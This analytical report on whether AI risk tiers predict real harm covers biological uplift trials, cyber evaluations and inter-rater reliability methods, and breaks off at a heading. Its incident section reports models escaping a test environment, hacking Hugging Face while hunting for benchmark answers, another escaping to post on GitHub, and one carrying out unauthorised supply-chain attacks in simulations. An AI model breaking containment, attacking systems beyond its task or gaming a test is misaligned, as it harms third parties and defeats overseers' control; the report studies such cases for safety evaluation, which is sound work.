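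The main result rests on nine people who succeeded. Its interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The pooled estimate has the same upper limit and suggests a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the study tracked.

The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that these models gave no uplift, but better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold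 increase.

### High scores, modest help

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models for their scores on biology benchmarks, where leading models were already outperforming experts. One benchmark was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions that include images, on which experts average 22.1%. Newer models than those in the trial score more than twice as high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview.

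A person with a model that beats experts on such a test can still fail in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models often produced incorrect DNA sequences for one of the tasks. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

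The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might have gained more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it measured help with particular skills rather than with a whole project.

The models in the trial included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called that decision a precaution, because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. The trial neither confirms nor refutes that worry, because participants could switch freely between models from three companies and nobody can isolate the effect of Opus 4. To test the tier, researchers would need to give some novices a model rated below the threshold and others a model rated above it, then compare their results.

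### Anthropic's trials

Until recently, few companies ran trials with people. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, checked seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups could use a version of Claude that had no safeguards, and others could not.

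Anthropic's 2026 trials also tested planning rather than laboratory work. For Mythos Preview, the company gave biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons 16 hours each to write a full protocol for a difficult, already published procedure. Graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
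|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but they still fell far short of Anthropic's threshold for notable performance, an average of fewer than 1.8 failures. Anthropic acknowledged that even a flawless protocol would leave a large gap, because the procedure is hard even for experts to carry out.

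These results also allow a rare check of whether better models give more uplift on the same task. The group with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group with the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With about ten people in each group, chance could easily explain this difference. The trial could therefore detect a large improvement, such as that of Mythos Preview over the internet alone, but it could not reliably rank similar models.

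Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, Mythos Preview's help with planning a catastrophic attack. It treated a median of 2 as a sign of capability at the lower tier, which covers known weapons. For the higher tier, which covers novel weapons, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. This rule is unusually explicit, since anyone with the ratings could apply it and get the same answer, but it relies on experts' impressions of how useful the model would be.

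The next round appeared in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic asked five teams of three people to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is too small for a reliable estimate of its size.

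The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might belong in the higher tier came from a defensive exercise on protecting a crop from disease. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using AI. Three of the teams had relevant specialist knowledge and three were generalist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested that the model had made up for the specialist knowledge they lacked. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

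Six teams are too few to support much of a conclusion. If the ranking were pure luck, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five (3 of the 15 possible pairs). Every team also had the model, so the exercise did not measure what anyone could do without it. The time saved is the graders' estimate.

### How the trials fed the decisions

The trials hardly affected Anthropic's decision on known weapons. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as meeting the lower threshold because earlier models had already come too close for it to rule out that they met it, and only strong contrary evidence would have changed its decision. On one automated virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both Mythos Preview's 0.81 and Anthropic's own mark of 0.80. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, and it kept the model in the tier. That explanation is plausible,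 but it means that falling below the mark did not count against the rating.

The trials mattered more for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold but was close to it. The crop exercise, a protein-prediction task and the specialists' high opinion of the model supported a higher rating, but the model was weak at original thinking and strategic judgement, and often developed a flawed plan instead of challenging it. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI's usefulness in real settings tends to lag behind them, a pattern that fits the findings of Hong and colleagues.

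Later models got similar ratings. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known weapons but below the higher threshold. It reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and also kept Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the November rating but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

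OpenAI relies more on automated tests for its highest biological tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four in which the model had to predict the results of unpublished biological experiments. Astra missed the cut-off on all four, scoring 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60 on one of them. OpenAI called the cut-offs preliminary and set three of them partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. No outcome data link a score of 0.60 to greater danger. Experts' forecasts for the novice trial were nearly double the actual success rate without AI and about five times the actual rate with it, which is a reason not to rely heavily on experts' guesses.

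### The tests behind Astra's Critical rating

Cyber tests are closer than biological tests to the harm they are meant to predict, because a model can break into a computer by itself, while a person with equipment and skill must act on its biological advice. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra broke into a real browser as an attacker would, though there was no victim.

The benchmarks were the weakest part of the evidence. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra scored perfectly even at the lowest effort setting, but memory may have helped. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

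OpenAI's replacement set contained 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the target software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Astra could not have memorized those two, so finding them is better evidence of ability than the perfect score.

In the expert-led tests, OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised this version lacked some protections that ordinary users have. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

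The security company Irregular independently tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges that require finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the success rates by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
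| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better than Sol at every level except Elite, where neither solved any of the seven challenges. But the difficulty labels don't match well with how hard the challenges were for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Solving "Hard" challenges would therefore be an uncertain basis for a tier.

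Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into hardened software. Differences in the targets, the time allowed or the number of helper agents could explain the mismatch. Astra's large advantage over Sol is well established, but Irregular's result adds to the doubt about whether Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems.

### Simulated attacks

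After breaking into one program, a serious attacker usually still has to move through a network, gain more access and reach something valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build, to test whether models can do this. One range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

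Anthropic has no cyber tier, so these results cannot be used to test one. The closest evidence for Astra comes from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a whole attack, adapt and recover from failures. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%.

AISI's cyber ranges favour the attacker because, as AISI acknowledged, they lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. A real company might notice an intruder and disconnect it. The results show what the models can do to a network with no active defenders. Testing the models against a trained defence team would show how much they can still do when someone responds to the attack.

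### The Hugging Face incident

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported that in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could attack software, and it had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models went looking for the answers instead of solving the tasks.

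One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Neither was rated Critical. OpenAI said that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved. Sol was probably in the High tier for cybersecurity, since OpenAI had treated some models as High in that area since February.

A real intrusion by models below the top tier doesn't refute the tiers. Cancer stage can predict relapse well across a large group even though some early-stage patients relapse. The harm was also far below what OpenAI counts as severe. But the incident counts against the simple view that danger starts at Critical.

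For the intrusion to happen, the models had to be able to break in and inclined to do so, and OpenAI's test environment had to let them out. OpenAI later concluded that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. A capability tier covers only whether a model is able to break in, so two models in the same tier could carry very different risks.

OpenAI later tested that inclination by adding tempting targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra never did, so Astra, the higher-tier model, was safer on this measure. But in September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models. The two sets of tests covered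 different situations, and neither gives a general ranking of how the models behave.

### What incident records leave out

The software developer Simon Willison traced the Hugging Face incident through public documents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and described an automated AI system, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Researchers could not have connected the incident to a tier without that admission, and a criminal who used a model would have no reason to identify it.

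The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, dates the event to July 11 and groups 12 reports under a single entry, so that one widely covered incident isn't counted as 12. There was another case that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had revealed a day earlier that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped a restricted environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

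Both cases became public because companies disclosed them. A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make some reports compulsory, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the law covers only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. The law also exempts events during structured testing, so the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test, might not have counted. Catastrophes are too rare to study, so researchers need less serious cases, and a database built on such reports would miss many of them.

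Counts of software flaws are much larger, but they are even harder to connect to tiers. Suppose the number of known flaws doubles in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 500 to 1,000, even though the share is unchanged.

A rise like that doesn't necessarily mean that AI has made attackers more dangerous. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and more searching turns up more flaws of every kind, including some that attackers were already using. Counts of flaws also don't identify which model, if any, an attacker used, so even a sharp change might not show whether models at Critical do more harm than models at High.

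### What an empty record proves

It is tempting to treat the absence of a catastrophe as evidence that the risk is small. Suppose that companies have released 20 models in a dangerous tier and none has led to a catastrophe. Suppose also that each model has the same chance *p* of leading to one during the period of observation, and that the models are independent. The probability of seeing no catastrophe at all is then

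(1 − p)²⁰

The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with the record makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. After twenty models without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is therefore about 14% per model. Dividing 3 by the number of models gives a quick approximation, in this case 15%.

| Models with no catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per model |
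|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 14% figure is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. There may be good reasons to think the true risk is far lower, but the clean record isn't one of them. If the risk were 5% per model, which would be alarming for a catastrophe, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no catastrophe among 20 models.

Related models may share a hidden weakness, so assuming independence makes the record look more informative than it is. If 20 related models provide only as much information as five independent ones, the bound rises to 45%. The calculation also covers only the period so far and the safeguards in use. Because of the treatment paradox, a clean record with strong safeguards is weak evidence that the same models would be safe without them.

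A record with no catastrophes is even less useful for comparing tiers. With ten models in each of two tiers and no catastrophe in either, the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe per model is 26% for both tiers. One tier could be many times more dangerous than the other, and the data would not show it.

### Substitutes for catastrophe

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when deaths are rare or take years to occur. They often measure something they can observe sooner, such as tumour shrinkage or blood pressure, instead of deaths. Such a substitute can mislead even when it is closely associated with the final outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a large randomised trial, patients on two of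 the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

A substitute measure of AI risk should change when the real risk changes. A benchmark score does poorly by this standard. If a company adds filters that block dangerous requests, the risk from misuse should fall, but the unfiltered model's score stays the same. The score can also rise because a model has memorized the answers, even though the model has become no more dangerous.

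An uplift trial is a better substitute because it measures what people achieve. It would be more convincing if the participants resembled likely attackers and did more than write a plan, and if researchers tested models from different tiers on the same task. Researchers could also test each model with and without its safeguards. If higher-tier models gave more uplift without safeguards, and safeguards removed most of that uplift, the trial would support both the tiers and the safeguards. It would still not measure how many people would try to cause harm.

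Recorded attempts could help test whether the tiers predict harm. A company that blocks a dangerous request can still count it, so attempts are less vulnerable than successful attacks to the treatment paradox, in which safeguards prevent the predicted harm and make the prediction look wrong. Strong safeguards may still reduce the count by persuading some people not to try. Counts also need to be adjusted for the number of users and how long models run unsupervised. Ten attempts among a thousand users is a far higher rate than ten among a hundred million, and a model that runs unsupervised for longer has more opportunities to do something unauthorised.

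Even with good records, comparing tiers would require many incidents. Suppose companies use models from two tiers equally, and models in the higher tier cause twice as many incidents. Two thirds of the incidents would then involve the higher tier. Researchers would need about 70 independent incidents to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that pattern from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know which model was involved in each incident.

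## How is agreement between raters measured and improved?

Researchers measure inter-rater reliability by having two or more people rate the same cases separately and comparing the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases to which the raters give the same rating. It can be high even when raters disagree about most of the dangerous cases, especially if those cases are rare.

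### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 cases is above or below a threshold.

| | Rater B: below | Rater B: above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: below | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Rater A: above | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 cases, but they would often agree by chance because one says "below" in 87% of cases and the other in 88%. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would say "below" in 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.6% of cases and both would say "above" in 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.6%, for a total of about 78% agreement.

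Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. These raters achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. At least one of them said "above" for 20 cases, and both said it for five of those.

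Now suppose that "below" and "above" cases are equally common. The raters agree on 43 "below" cases and 42 "above" cases, and still disagree on 15. Raw agreement is again 85%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.70. Kappa depends on both the raters and the mix of cases, and equally skilled raters tend to get a lower kappa when one category is rare. A published kappa is much easier to interpret alongside the full table.

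Chong, Hickie and colleagues (2023) provide such a table in *Digital Application of Clinical Staging to Support Stratification*. They tested an algorithm that assigns psychiatric stages from an online questionnaire, using the answers of 131 people aged 16 to 25 at Australian youth mental health services. The algorithm put each person in stage 1a, for mild and non-specific symptoms, or "1b+", for anything more serious. Two psychiatrists who had helped develop the staging model read the same answers and jointly rated each person.

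| | Algorithm: 1a | Algorithm: 1b+ |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists: 1a | 16 | 4 |
| Psychiatrists: 1b+ | 8 | 103 |

The algorithm matched the psychiatrists in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.67. Someone who put everybody in 1b+ without reading the answers would have matched them in 85% of cases, with a kappa of 0.

The psychiatrists rated together, so the study can't show whether the algorithm disagreed with them more than they would have disagreed with each other. Martínez-Cao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 between raters in an earlier study of 209 young people, though those raters chose between more stages. The algorithm and the psychiatrists also relied on the same questionnaire, so they could have agreed and both been wrong if a young person played down their symptoms.

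### Near misses in emergency triage

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between stages I and II as no better than one between stages I and IV. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that one rater puts in level i and the other in level j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. With quadratic weights, the penalty is (i − j)², so it is 1 when the raters differ by one level and 9 when they differ by three.

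The choice of measure makes a large difference in emergency triage, where staff rate how urgently each patient needs care. The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5. *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool* (Slatter, Nippak and colleagues, 2026) compared two ratings for each of 1,651 ambulance calls in Eastern Ontario. The first was the level that paramedics recorded when they reached the patient. For the second, a paramedic with 31 years of experience, who had not seen the first rating, entered the details of the call into a smartphone app that calculates the level.

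The two ratings matched in 55% of calls, but the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.78. Chance agreement was about 20%, so the ordinary kappa was about 0.44. Most disagreements must have been small, or the weighted kappa would have been much lower.

| Level | Of the calls that either rater put at this level, share that both did |
|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 82% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 18% |
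| 5 | 44% |

The paper's text calls these figures kappas, but they are simple proportions. Agreement was highest at the two ends of the scale, partly because raters can confuse an end level with only one neighbouring level. Slatter and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of calls from each level. The same paramedics would probably get a lower weighted kappa in daily work if most calls there fall in the middle levels.

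Ratings that differ by only one level still matter if treatment changes between those levels. Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) asked 34 Swedish ambulance nurses to rate 30 written cases as green, yellow, orange or red in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*. All the nurses had some training in the system. Nine cases received all four colours, and another 13 received three.

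The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Alpha was 0.60 on the four-colour scale. When they merged the colours into two levels, high urgency (orange or red) and low urgency (green or yellow), alpha fell to 0.47. If one nurse picks yellow and another picks orange, they are one step apart on the full scale but disagree completely about whether the patient is urgent.

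Researchers also use different words for similar scores, so the number is more informative than the word. Deshayes and colleagues describe any alpha below 0.67 as "poor", while Chong and colleagues call a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

### Intraclass correlation and the effect of training

When stages have an order, researchers can also treat them as numbers and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between patients:

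ICC = σ²_patients / (σ²_patients + σ²_raters + σ²_error)

The σ² terms are variances. The rater term covers habits such as always rating one stage too high, and the error term covers everything else. If the variances are 3.0 for patients, 0.4 for raters and 0.6 for error, the ICC is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. If the same raters move to a clinic where patients are more alike and the patient variance is 1.0, the ICC falls to 0.50 even though the raters' mistakes are no larger.

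*Staging and profiling for schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Berendsen, van der Paardt and colleagues, 2020) used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to test whether a short course made staging more consistent. Between January 2015 and January 2016, assessors who had not taken the course staged 114 hospital patients, and their ICC was 0.58. In 2018, assessors who had taken it staged 100 other patients, and their ICC was 0.76.

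The researchers did not assign the training at random, and other things may have changed between the two periods. But an easier mix of patients probably doesn't explain the improvement. The second group was spread slightly less widely across the stages, according to counts listed by Martínez-Cao and colleagues, and that would normally lower the ICC. *Exploration of symptom dimensions and duration of untreated psychosis* (Berendsen, Van and colleagues, 2020) gives a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.83 for the trained assessors' ICC, so even after training, somewhere between a sixth and a third of the variation in ratings came from the raters and from error.

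Training does not always help this much. According to *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, intensive training may have brought psychiatrists' estimates of patients' capacity to work closer together, but it did not change their reliability. This can happen if training leads everyone to give more moderate ratings, which are closer together but no more useful for telling patients apart.

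### Written anchors, separate components and practice cases

An anchor is a concrete description of what a rating means. For example, "less than two days a week of structured activities" is easier to check than "serious problems with daily activities", which is vague. Berendsen, van Tricht and colleagues (2020) tested anchors like this one in three steps in *The bumpy road to achieve reliability of clinical profile characteristics*. In each step, two clinicians independently scored written reports on patients with recent psychotic symptoms. The first step used short definitions, the second used a manual with examples, and the third used a longer manual that also specified where in the report to look. The table gives the ICC for five of the ratings.

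| Rating | Short definitions (99 patients) | Manual (20 patients) | Longer manual (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidality over lifetime | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Physical health | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Daily activities | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Adverse life events | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Support from relatives | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Agreement improved on some ratings and got much worse on others. Each of the later steps had only 20 patients, so much of this could be chance. The 95% interval for the last figure on daily activities runs from −0.10 to 0.66. One of the two clinicians was also replaced after the first step. The results are a good reason to measure agreement again whenever someone rewrites the instructions, and to use more than 20 cases.

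Rating each component separately makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. The Swedish nurses combined vital signs, the patient's mobility, any injury and a list of warning symptoms, and could then raise the level by hand if they were still worried. Removing these overrides raised alpha only from 0.60 to 0.62, even though they were used in 25 of the 30 cases. Differences in the mobility ratings moved patients across the line between low and high urgency in just four cases, and in three of those only a few nurses disagreed with the rest. The choice of warning symptoms is therefore a likely source of much of the disagreement, and a better place to start than banning overrides.

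Practice cases let raters compare their answers with an expert's before they rate real patients. In *Assessment of Response to Lithium Maintenance Treatment in Bipolar Disorder*, 70 investigators rated 12 written cases and then received annotated versions and guidelines. Afterwards, 48 investigators rated 16 new, more complex cases. Harder cases are good preparation for real work, but they could hide an improvement from the training.

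Some projects require raters to pass a test before they start. In *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program*, raters had to meet set standards of agreement with an expert on the main clinical measures, and the ICCs were all above 0.8. The raters also wrote up their cases in detail so that colleagues could review the ratings on conference calls.

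### How a fixed rule can raise agreement and lower validity

The Australian algorithm uses fixed rules, which give the same answer every time they receive the same information. *Right Care, First Time* (Iorfino, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) sets out these rules in detail. To reach stage 1b, a person must have at least moderate difficulty functioning in daily life and sufficiently serious symptoms, such as moderate depression. Moderate depression requires a score of at least 11 on one common questionnaire, or 10 on another, along with other specific signs. Anyone who doesn't meet the conditions for stage 1b or above goes into stage 1a.

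These rules always give the same stage for the same answers, whereas two psychiatrists would sometimes disagree. But the algorithm put eight people in stage 1a whom the psychiatrists put in a higher stage. These eight had little anxiety and an average depression score of 9.9, just under the cut-off. Their average score for difficulty functioning was 17.4 out of 40, about twice the 8.9 of the people whom everyone put in stage 1a. Under the rules, a high score for difficulty functioning cannot make up for a depression score just below the cut-off.

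Chong and colleagues suspected that the algorithm was not sensitive enough to problems with functioning, which can affect a person's risk of getting worse. If they are right, replacing the psychiatrists with the algorithm would make the ratings perfectly repeatable but send some people at higher risk to less intensive care. The study did not follow up these eight people, so nobody has shown whether the psychiatrists or the algorithm rated them correctly.

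The Canadian triage app has a similar rule, which assigns level 2 to anyone who has taken a high-risk substance such as an opioid, even if everything else is normal. Ontario's guide for paramedics relies on clinical signs instead. The app's rule may be sensible, since a patient who has overdosed can deteriorate quickly. But that everyone using the app would get the same answer is not evidence that the answer is right, because a rule that put every patient at level 3 would also produce perfect raw agreement.

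### Blind double rating and adjudication

In blind double rating, two people rate every case without seeing each other's answers. This prevents a junior rater from simply copying a senior one, and it also allows researchers to average the ratings. If a single rating has reliability R, and the raters' errors are independent, the average of k ratings has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For the untrained schizophrenia assessors, R was 0.58. Averaging two of their ratings would raise it to about 0.73, nearly as high as for a single rating after the course, and averaging three would raise it to about 0.80. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the raters share, such as those caused by a badly worded definition.

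An average can also fall between two stages, so someone has to choose one. In adjudication, a third person or a panel decides the disputed cases. Iorfino and colleagues recommend sending any disagreement between a clinician and the algorithm to a team with a mix of specialists. Adjudication always produces a final answer, which can hide frequent disagreement, so researchers need to report how often the raters agreed before adjudication.

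### Recording ambiguity

Some cases are so close to a boundary between levels that good raters will keep disagreeing. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models judge medical urgency, keeps these cases separate. It has 914 cases and four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The levels for 247 cases came from existing datasets. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, with five independent ratings per case, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable.

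The researchers then measured the disagreement between every pair of ratings. Overlapping labels counted as 0, and other pairs counted as the square of the number of levels between them. A case counted as ambiguous if its average disagreement was above 0.75. This applied to 217 cases, which is 24% of the whole test and 33% of the cases that the physicians rated.

Two invented cases show the line between consensus and ambiguity. If three physicians choose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and two choose "go to the emergency department now", six of the ten pairs of physicians differ by one level. The average difference is 0.6, so the case counts as a consensus, even though the physicians are split over whether the patient needs emergency care. If instead one physician chooses "within weeks", three choose "24–48 hours" and one chooses the emergency department, the average is 1.0 and the case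 counts as ambiguous, although four of the five would not send the patient to the emergency department.

Alpha was 0.55 across all the rated cases, 0.86 in the consensus group and 0.04 in the ambiguous group. The researchers sorted cases into these groups by how much the physicians disagreed, which largely explains the last two figures. The overall figure of 0.55 better reflects how well the physicians agreed, but it still overstates their agreement because a physician who chose two levels counted as agreeing with anyone who chose either one.

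Assigning each ambiguous case a single level would have hidden how easily that level could change. When Linzmayer and colleagues replaced one physician's rating with an AI model's, the panel's middle rating changed in 32% to 39% of the ambiguous cases, depending on the model. A senior adjudicator would not have settled these cases either, since a physician who reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous ones agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six.

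Keeping all five ratings preserves this information, and a short note on why the raters disagreed makes it more useful. If they lacked a test result, someone can run the test. If they read a definition differently, someone can rewrite it. If they had the same facts and read the definition the same way, the case may lie on the boundary, in which case "between levels 3 and 4" is more accurate than either level alone.

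## Would different assessors put an AI model in the same tier?

Assessors of AI models, like physicians, can disagree because they use different definitions, have different evidence or judge the same evidence differently. Two companies could agree on how the tiers are defined and still place a model in different ones because one company tested it more thoroughly. They could also share every test result and disagree about what the results mean. Anthropic concedes that because its policy asks for strong arguments instead of fixed tests, one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

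### One model under three cyber policies

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how the three companies define dangerous cyber ability in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI's tiers depend on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Google's Critical level depends on whether a model adds severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber tiers have no such baseline.

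Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the danger but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic's August risk report still left cyber out of the main threats, an omission Mowshowitz called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the wording matters. Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

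| Policy | Likely rating of Mythos Preview | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tier | The policy has no cyber threshold |
| OpenAI: High | Met | The model automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI: Critical | Arguable | Assessors would have to decide whether the targets amount to "many" hardened critical systems, and whether the flaws cover every level of severity |
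| Google: Critical | Uncertain | The answer depends on how much damage attackers would add by using the model |

The OpenAI and Google rows are inferences from the companies' wording, not ratings by either company. Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners because of its cyber abilities, but said its policy did not require this. Someone who compared only the official tiers would not learn that Anthropic found those abilities alarming.

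A model can meet OpenAI's High definition without meeting Google's. Anterola and colleagues express the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 2% of them and cause $500,000 of damage each time, for a total of $10 million. With a model that automates the attacks, they make 2,000 attempts and succeed in 4%, so the total rises to $40 million. The model could be at High, but an extra $30 million a year may be far from severe. If the same attackers chose targets where each success cost $50 million, the extra harm would be $3 billion.

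The tier also depends on who can access the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public release, lower for restricted access and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. A factor of 0.05 would reduce the $3 billion to $150 million. Two assessors who agree on what the model can do could therefore still put it in different tiers if they assume different kinds of release.

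Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High and Google's Critical similar enough to share a common minimum, while OpenAI's Critical has no counterpart at the other two companies. But once both definitions are converted into expected harm, much of the disagreement is about the numbers instead of the wording. They use an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues (2026) that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Small differences of opinion can also greatly change the estimated chance that an attack succeeds, because an attack usually has several stages that must all work. With five stages, a 90% chance at each gives a 59% chance overall, while 80% at each gives 33%. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrations.

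They found it easier to write a common minimum for automated research because it can be based on the pace of AI progress. Even so, the companies set different thresholds. A model that doubled the pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Assessors can also interpret the same wording differently. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams to develop them. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic had meant a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, so it rated Mythos Preview below the threshold. It revised the wording in May,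 but until then an outsider who had only the policy could reasonably have chosen the higher tier.

### How testing effort changes the result

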